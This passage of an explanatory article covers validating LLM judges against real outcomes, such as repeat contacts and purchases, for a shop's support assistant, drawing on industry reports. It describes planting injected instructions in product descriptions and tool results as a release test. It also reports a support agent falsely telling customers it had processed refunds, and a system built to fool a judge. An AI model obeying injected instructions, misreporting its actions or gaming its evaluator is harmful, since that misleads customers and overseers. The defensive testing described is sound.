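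The regression had learned from several hundred labels from the same experts, while Qwen3-Max had only a written rubric, which probably explains part of the gap. More importantly, the experts assigned the labels after reading the conversations, and users didn't report their own satisfaction, so 0.80 measures agreement with experts' estimates of satisfaction. The scores also reduced the statistical noise in the company's A/B tests by 4.5%, which makes the tests slightly more precise but doesn't show that conversations with higher scores helped users more.

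Snap has compared its judge, which rates how well an advertised product fits a user's past activity, with what users actually did. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports four A/B tests of new ways to select products, and in all four the judge's score, clicks and purchases rose together. Across six selection methods, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of selected products that users went on to buy.

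Those results are encouraging, but they cover only six methods, ranging from random selection to products the user had already looked at. When the researchers compared scores and purchase rates by day and method, the correlation was only 0.50. All four A/B tests were successes, so they can't show whether the score would have warned of a failure. One change raised the judge's score half as much as another but raised purchases more (2.6% against 1.5%), so larger gains in score didn't reliably mean larger gains in purchases.

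In the most thorough comparison, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to an AI assistant within six hours. They then used past A/B tests to calibrate its scores, converting them into predicted changes in engagement. The calibration also used other information, including whether the new model was more or less capable than the old one. They applied this calibration unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. F1 in the table combines the share of definite predictions that were right with the share of significant changes they caught.

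| Comparisons | F1, raw score | F1, calibrated | Wrong direction, raw | Wrong direction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34% | 81% | 31 | 0 |
| 35 between models of different capability | 3% | 97% | 31 | 0 |
| 78 between models of similar capability | 63% | 67% | 0 | 0 |

When the models differed in capability, the raw score nearly always got the direction wrong, and the calibration corrected this mainly because it included the difference in capability. For models of similar capability, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. On another set of comparisons, five other evaluators in use at Meta, some of them LLM judges, had an F1 of 0% to 47%. They may have measured qualities other than engagement, so these results don't show that they judge quality badly. Engagement also doesn't show that users were helped. If customers kept returning to a shop's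 support assistant, the shop would worry that it wasn't solving their problems.

A judge's criteria can also differ in how well they predict an outcome. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 60 sales conversations between customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and its human consultants on seven criteria, then compared the scores with verified purchases. Scores for finding out what the customer needed had a correlation of 0.368 with buying, while scores for remembering earlier parts of the conversation had a correlation of 0.018. The combined score had a correlation of 0.272, lower than the best criterion alone, though with 60 conversations the difference could be chance. Customers who already intended to buy may also have explained their needs more readily, which would raise the score without any help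 from the consultant.

In 60 human conversations that the researchers sampled at random from buyers and non-buyers, higher scores went with more sales. Their pilot study had seemed to show the opposite, but it mixed human conversations taken from completed sales with AI conversations chosen for high engagement. The AI conversations scored slightly higher but led to no purchases.

### Running the comparison at the shop

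The shop can start with records it already has. The team could randomly sample 2,000 of last month's conversations about orders, run the judge on them with the full resolution rubric, and look up which customers wrote again about the same order within a week. The team should choose this outcome and the one-week limit before looking at the results, or it may pick whichever version makes the judge look best.

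| Order | Judge's verdict | Conversations | Wrote again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Pass | 1,700 | 204 | 12% |
| All | Fail | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| In the warehouse | Pass | 1,400 | 108 | 8% |
| In the warehouse | Fail | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Shipped | Pass | 300 | 96 | 32% |
| Shipped | Fail | 200 | 72 | 36% |

Overall, customers were 18 percentage points more likely to write again after a conversation the judge failed than after one it passed. But shipped orders cause more repeat contacts whatever the verdict, and they account for two-thirds of the failed conversations. The gap is 10 points for orders still in the warehouse and only 4 points for shipped orders, and the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The shop can therefore learn something from the score about customers whose orders are in the warehouse, but perhaps nothing about the others.

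The supervisor should then read some of the 96 shipped-order conversations that passed but led the customer to write again. They might show that the assistant offers a return without explaining how to get a label, which no criterion mentions. The supervisor should also phone some of the customers who didn't write again, because silence could mean that they gave up. Even 10 or 20 calls may reveal problems that nobody at the shop has thought of, as the MyScholarQA interviews did.

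The shop needs an A/B test to find out whether a new version of the assistant helps. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who writes again gets the same assistant. Before the test, the shop should record the result it expects from the judge's scores. One correct prediction could be luck, so the shop should keep a list of predictions and results over several tests, including tests of changes that failed.

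If the shop can't wait for the outcome every time, it can calibrate the judge on a small sample with both scores and outcomes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this approach on 4,961 stored prompts and five systems. Using the expensive measure for only 5% of the data, they ordered 99% of system pairs correctly. They also check a small new sample for each system, because a calibration that works for one may not work for another. In their test, this check caught a system designed to fool the judge. Stored prompts can't show how live customers would behave, so the shop would still have to try the method on its own outcomes.

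### When scores rise and outcomes don't

Suppose the team rewrites the assistant's instructions and, according to the judge, false cancellations fall from 7% of conversations to almost none. An A/B test then shows no clear drop in repeat contacts.

The test may have been too small. If 40% of customers with a false cancellation write again within a week, compared with 13% of everyone else, the overall rate is about 15%. Removing every false cancellation would lower it only to 13%. The shop would need about 4,700 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With 1,000 per version, the chance would be about 25%. A week may also be too short, since some customers won't discover the problem until the parcel arrives.

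If the test was large enough, the supervisor can label a random sample from each version without knowing which version is which. If the labels show no improvement, the error is in the judge's scores. The assistant may have started to use misleading phrases that the judge misses. In that case, the team should correct the criterion and measure the judge's error rates again.

When the labels do show an improvement, the problem is elsewhere. Li and colleagues recommend checking first whether the training label tracks the real outcome, then whether the scorer responds to changes in the assistant, and then whether the test cases and calculations match live use. The order matters because fixing a later step can't make up for a fault in an earlier one. For the shop, the first question is whether repeat contacts are a good sign of unsolved problems. If customers now write again because the assistant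 honestly tells them to check back tomorrow, the shop needs to change the outcome it measures rather than the assistant.

The criterion may also be sound but have little effect on the outcome. The shop should still keep it, because telling a customer something false about an order is a failure even if the customer never writes again. But the shop should report only that false cancellations have fallen, not that the assistant solves more problems. Giving more weight to the criteria that best predicted past outcomes could make the combined score more useful. When Chen and colleagues did this, their score's correlation with purchases rose to 0.351. The team would have to test the new weights on later conversations.

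If repeat contacts rise along with the scores, the shop should hold back the new version until someone has read the conversations behind the increase. It shouldn't make reducing repeat contacts the new target, because the assistant could reduce them by making the contact page harder to find.

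## Choosing the evaluators for one product

The shop can't test every possible failure this thoroughly. *Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues, draws on practice at Airbnb and recommends three to five well-calibrated LLM judges over 20 to 30 noisy ones. If each judge wrongly fails 2% of good conversations and their mistakes are independent, twenty judges would raise at least one false alarm on 33% of good conversations, while four would do so on 8%. The team has to decide which failures need a judge, which can be checked with code alone, and which can be left to an occasional read-through.

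### Five questions about each failure

1. Can code check it? If so, use code.
2. Would it be a failure in any product? If so, try a template first.
3. Does the judge's prompt contain the evidence? If not, add it or measure something else.
4. How rare and how costly is it? Rare failures need specially written test cases, and costly ones may need a check on every reply.
5. What will the team do with the score? The answer determines which errors it can tolerate.

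Code that reads the shop's own records needs no human labels. For a cancellation, hamel.dev suggests checking that the assistant chose the right tool, passed the right order number and received a success message, and that the order's status changed before the assistant told the customer it was canceled. A language model is needed only to recognize that statement. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a simpler check. Yelp's support chatbot often invented web links, so a program now verifies that every link in a reply comes from a help article the chatbot retrieved.

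Sometimes a team can prevent a failure instead of measuring it. Yelp's chatbot answers every cancellation request with fixed text because of the financial and legal risk. The shop could have its software, instead of the model, write the confirmation after the tool succeeds. The model might still imply a cancellation in another message, but this would probably happen less often.

The second question matters because judges are most accurate on standards that most companies share. Wu, in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation*, reports near-perfect accuracy at Instacart, a grocery delivery company, for criteria such as politeness. Accuracy was just over 90% for criteria that depend on how Instacart works, with company knowledge added to the prompts. For example, a customer might write that the shopper's card was declined and mention their own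 digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with a company card, so a reply about the wallet is irrelevant, but a judge without this information would probably pass it.

For the fourth question, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, lists factors that make a failure more severe or more likely. A failure is more severe when the public uses the product, when it could harm vulnerable people, or when the product is connected to other systems. It is more likely when nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. The shop's assistant can cancel orders without a person's approval, so it rates high on both severity and likelihood.

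Confirming a very low failure rate takes many test cases. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash tests its support chatbot on simulated customers. For some failures, DoorDash keeps improving the chatbot until 99.9% of test conversations pass. If 200 conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and even then only if the judge misses nothing. DoorDash can run 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes, so 3,000 would take little more than an hour.

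### Guardrail, release test and monitor

A guardrail checks a reply before the customer sees it and can block it. A release test runs a new version of the assistant on a fixed set of cases before launch. A monitor scores customer conversations after they happen, usually only a sample of them. An evaluator that is good enough for one of these uses can be harmful in another.

| | Guardrail | Release test | Monitor |
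|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | Withholds a good reply | Delays a good version | Wastes a reader's time, or inflates the failure rate |
| A missed failure | Reaches the customer | Reaches every customer who meets it | Makes the failure rate look too low |
| Time available | Milliseconds to a few seconds | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Best suited to | Clear rules and serious harm | Known failures and important tasks | Trends and new problems |

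Guardrails must raise very few false alarms, and hamel.dev treats each one as a bug in the product. LLM judges are usually unsuitable as guardrails because they raise too many false alarms and are slow, though a team could use one on the few replies that a faster check flags as doubtful.

A small false-alarm rate can also make release tests unreliable. Suppose a release has to pass all 150 test cases, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies. A version with no faults would pass only 22% of the time. Code doesn't have this problem when the rule is exact, so it is the better choice for any check that can block a release on its own.

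Dropbox's rules for its search assistant Dash follow this pattern. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) explains that about 150 queries run automatically on every proposed change and return results in under ten minutes. A failed yes-or-no check, such as whether a reply includes citations, stops the change. Breaking a numerical limit, such as a response time of at most five seconds for 95% of queries, blocks deployment. The team tracks scores for tone and formatting over time but doesn't use them to block changes.

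An LLM judge can still justify stopping a release if people investigate the replies it flags. In 2024, Fin, a company with a customer-support agent of the same name, gave the agent access to the whole conversation instead of a summary. The company's hallucination judge then flagged many more replies, because the agent had started telling customers it had processed their refunds, which it couldn't do. Fin held back the release and spent about two months fixing the problem. The final version resolved more conversations than the original and hallucinated less.

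A fairly general judge caught this by checking whether the agent's sources supported its answers. This worked because the agent had no way to process refunds, so every claim to have processed one was false. The shop's assistant can cancel orders, so its judge would still need the tool's result.

When people labelled a sample of conversations, Fin also found that the judges checking whether the agent followed customers' instructions were too harsh. Without those labels, Fin would have kept blocking good changes.

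Judges also add noise to comparisons between versions. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht found that the same judge's scores at Airbnb drifted by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements were typically only 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical, so Airbnb now stores each verdict and reuses it when the same output comes up. This stops identical outputs from getting different scores, but it also preserves any wrong verdict.

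For a monitor, the team should decide in advance what will trigger an investigation. hamel.dev suggests acting when the lower end of the failure rate's confidence interval crosses a threshold. Suppose the shop's threshold is 2% for false cancellations, and an error-free judge finds 12 false cancellations in 400 cancellation messages. The rate is 3%, but the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, so the team would wait for more data. This rule prevents overreaction to chance, but it is too slow for a data leak, where one confirmed case is reason enough to investigate.

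A monitor can also look for signs of trouble instead of measuring quality. Langfuse (2026), which makes software for monitoring language-model products, uses LLM judges on its own chatbot to find conversations in which users disagree with an answer, complain or ask something outside the chatbot's scope. A short piece of code also flags messages in capital letters as a sign of frustration. People then read the flagged conversations.

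### Eight questions for the support assistant

The table applies the procedure to the shop.

| Question | Evaluator and use | Reason | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant abuse customers? | Toxicity template on replies only, as a monitor | Insults are visible in the text and wrong in nearly every product | Few flags on several hundred ordinary replies; invented insults caught |
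| Does it reveal another customer's data? | Code that compares account numbers, as a guardrail | The reply's text doesn't show whose data it contains | Test cases where the lookup fetches the wrong record |
| Does it obey injected instructions? | Code limits on refunds and discounts, as a guardrail; planted instructions, as a release test | The harm comes from the action, not the attempt | Attacks planted in product descriptions and tool results |
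| Does it announce cancellations without the tool's success? | LLM judge with the tool's result, as a release test and monitor | Code can't recognize every wording | Both error rates on 100–200 labelled replies; edited conversations |
| Does it state the wrong refund rule? | LLM judge with the current policy, as a release test and monitor | The shop's rules may differ from common practice | Labelled replies on each rule, especially the unusual ones |
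| Is its tone right? | LLM judge with examples, as a monitor | Mistakes cost little, and people disagree | Reasonable agreement between two members of staff |
| Does it hand over to a person at the right time? | Code for explicit requests; LLM judge for other cases, as a release test | Some hand-offs follow a rule, and others take judgment | Labelled conversations that needed a person and ones that didn't |
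| Did it solve the problem? | Order records, repeat contacts and A/B tests | The conversation doesn't contain the outcome | Evidence that the outcome reflects solved problems |

The strongest protection against injected instructions is to limit what the assistant can do. If the refund tool rejects any amount above the price paid, an attacker who fools the assistant still can't get a larger refund. The release test can plant an instruction in an outside seller's product description, then check the order records for an unauthorized discount. An injection could also make the assistant recommend a fraudulent website. Yelp's link check wouldn't necessarily stop this, because the link would come from a document the assistant had retrieved. The shop should therefore allow only links to its own site.

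The test for hand-offs has to include conversations that need a person and conversations that don't. If every test case needs a person, an assistant that hands over every conversation will pass. Anthropic had a similar problem when testing whether Claude searched the web at the right times, so it included questions that needed a search and questions that didn't. Hand-offs can also get worse while other results improve. Fin has held back changes that clearly improved its resolution rate because its judges found problems such as worse hand-offs.

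The shop also has to decide whether its judges should grade only results or the steps as well. Jain's *How we evaluate AI agents across 1,000+ production scenarios* describes agents that process invoices and service requests for companies that manage housing communities. The original grader checked every step of the written procedure in order and failed many agents that had reached the right decision in a different way. Jain redesigned it to pass an agent unless there was clear evidence of a wrong outcome, so an agent can now skip a step marked "mandatory" and still pass.

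This greatly reduced false failures, but Jain doesn't report how many real failures the more lenient grader misses. For the shop, some steps matter even when the result is right. If the assistant reads out order details without verifying the customer's identity, nobody is harmed if the customer is the account holder, but the next person might not be. The judge should therefore ignore the order of steps except where a step protects someone.

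### What the evaluators cost

The three LLM judges in the table for cancellations, refund rules and hand-offs need full validation. Labeling 150 conversations for each judge, at three minutes per label, would take the supervisor 22.5 hours. Some conversations can be used for more than one judge, but finding enough real failures will take extra time.

Maintenance takes more time over a year. hamel.dev recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week and at least 100 new ones in each larger review, which a mature product might need monthly. At three minutes each, reading 20 traces a week and another 100 a month would take the supervisor about 110 hours a year. Much of this reading would be worthwhile even without judges.

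Judge calls are cheaper, but the cost depends on how many conversations the shop scores. Suppose it has 30,000 conversations a month and each call costs two cents. Running three judges on every conversation would cost $1,800 a month. Running them on 5%, the share of live traffic in an example by Girme and colleagues, would cost $90. If the earlier share of 20% still holds, about 300 of the 1,500 sampled conversations would contain a cancellation message, which is enough for a rough monthly rate. The code that compares account numbers should run on every conversation, since a 5% sample would miss about 95% of leaks.

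The shop can save more by running the cancellation judge only on conversations that mention cancelling. It shouldn't select them by whether the assistant called the cancellation tool, because the assistant might announce a cancellation without calling the tool. According to LangChain, scoring a live trace in LangSmith can also add to the bill by moving the trace to longer, more expensive storage, unless the team switches this off.

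According to hamel.dev, how often an evaluator runs should depend on its cost, how often it still finds failures, and how much harm those failures would do. An expensive judge of general answer quality that passes everything could run every two weeks or be retired. A judge that checks for leaks of confidential legal information should run before each release, even if it also passes everything.

### When to validate again

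The team can test a changed judge on its old labels, but it needs new labels when the conversations change.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, or an update by its provider | Run the judge on the labelled test set again |
| New judge prompt | Do the same, with labels that nobody used to write the prompt |
| New user group, such as customers writing in Spanish | Label conversations from that group and report its error rates separately |
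| Changed feature, such as cancelling part of an order | Revise the criterion, then label new conversations |
| New prompt or model for the assistant | Label a random sample of its replies |

Small changes to the assistant's prompt matter too. Kulkarni and colleagues found that changing a single word in an instruction could make Dash's citations much less accurate. They also compare judges with human labels every few weeks, and engineers review 5% to 10% of the regression tests by hand for each release.

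Using the same judge before and after release doesn't replace this check. Warne and colleagues report that a redesign reduced hallucinations by 90% in simulations and that the improvement carried over to live conversations. But DoorDash monitors live conversations with the same evaluations it uses in testing, so any type of hallucination the judge misses would go uncounted in both.

An evaluator that isn't maintained often passes everything. This may mean that the assistant has improved, or that the test cases are too easy. When Jain added harder cases, such as invoices close to an approval limit, one model's pass rate fell from 91% to 80%, although the model hadn't changed. The higher figure had come mostly from easy cases.

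A very low score can also result from faults in the evaluator. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After corrections and a less restrictive set-up for the model, the score rose to 95%.

Other signs are easier to miss. If the shop's developers rename the cancellation tool, the judge's prompt may stop including the tool's results, and the failure rate could jump or fall to zero overnight. The team should therefore track how often the judge returns "not applicable" and how often its input is empty. It is also a bad sign if staff have stopped reading the conversations the judge flags, perhaps because most flags are wrong. Each evaluator needs a named owner who can correct or remove it. At the shop, the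 supervisor could own the criteria and a developer could own the data in the prompts.

### When a general template is the better choice

A new product has no traces to learn from, so a template can be a sensible start. *Create evaluators from templates* (Schäfer, 2026) describes editable Langfuse templates, including some that check for signs of a conversation going wrong. A shop launching its first assistant could use one of those to choose conversations to read, along with a toxicity template and a check for card numbers. It should add tests for rules it already knows, such as the 14-day return period. After reading the first 100 or so conversations, it can decide which templates to replace.

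A shared test is also useful when one organization has to apply the same minimum standard to many products. The Singapore government's Litmus service, which IMDA describes, gives public agencies 1,600 prompts to test whether their chatbots produce unsafe or embarrassing replies. By default, a chatbot passes if at least 95% of its replies are safe. If every agency wrote its own test, a central team couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a safer chatbot or an easier test.

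hamel.dev argues that a company should standardize how its teams develop evaluators, not the metrics themselves, and that scores are comparable only when the checks and test data are. Litmus meets much of that condition because agencies can use the same prompts. But a chatbot can pass at 95% with 80 unsafe replies out of 1,600, and some of those could be serious. IMDA therefore says that even one failure needs investigation if it involves something like harmful specialist advice. An agency would also need its own tests for data leakage, because IMDA considers this too dependent on each product's data for a public benchmark.

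The third case is a regulatory duty. If a law defines prohibited content or sets a required accuracy, a company can't substitute a standard that suits its product better. IMDA recommends allowing no failures on tests for illegal content and for topics such as self-harm. It also warns that a product with a perfect score could still produce such content in cases the test doesn't cover. The company can use the shared test to show that it meets the required standard on known cases, and add its own cases for the ways its customers might encounter the same harm.
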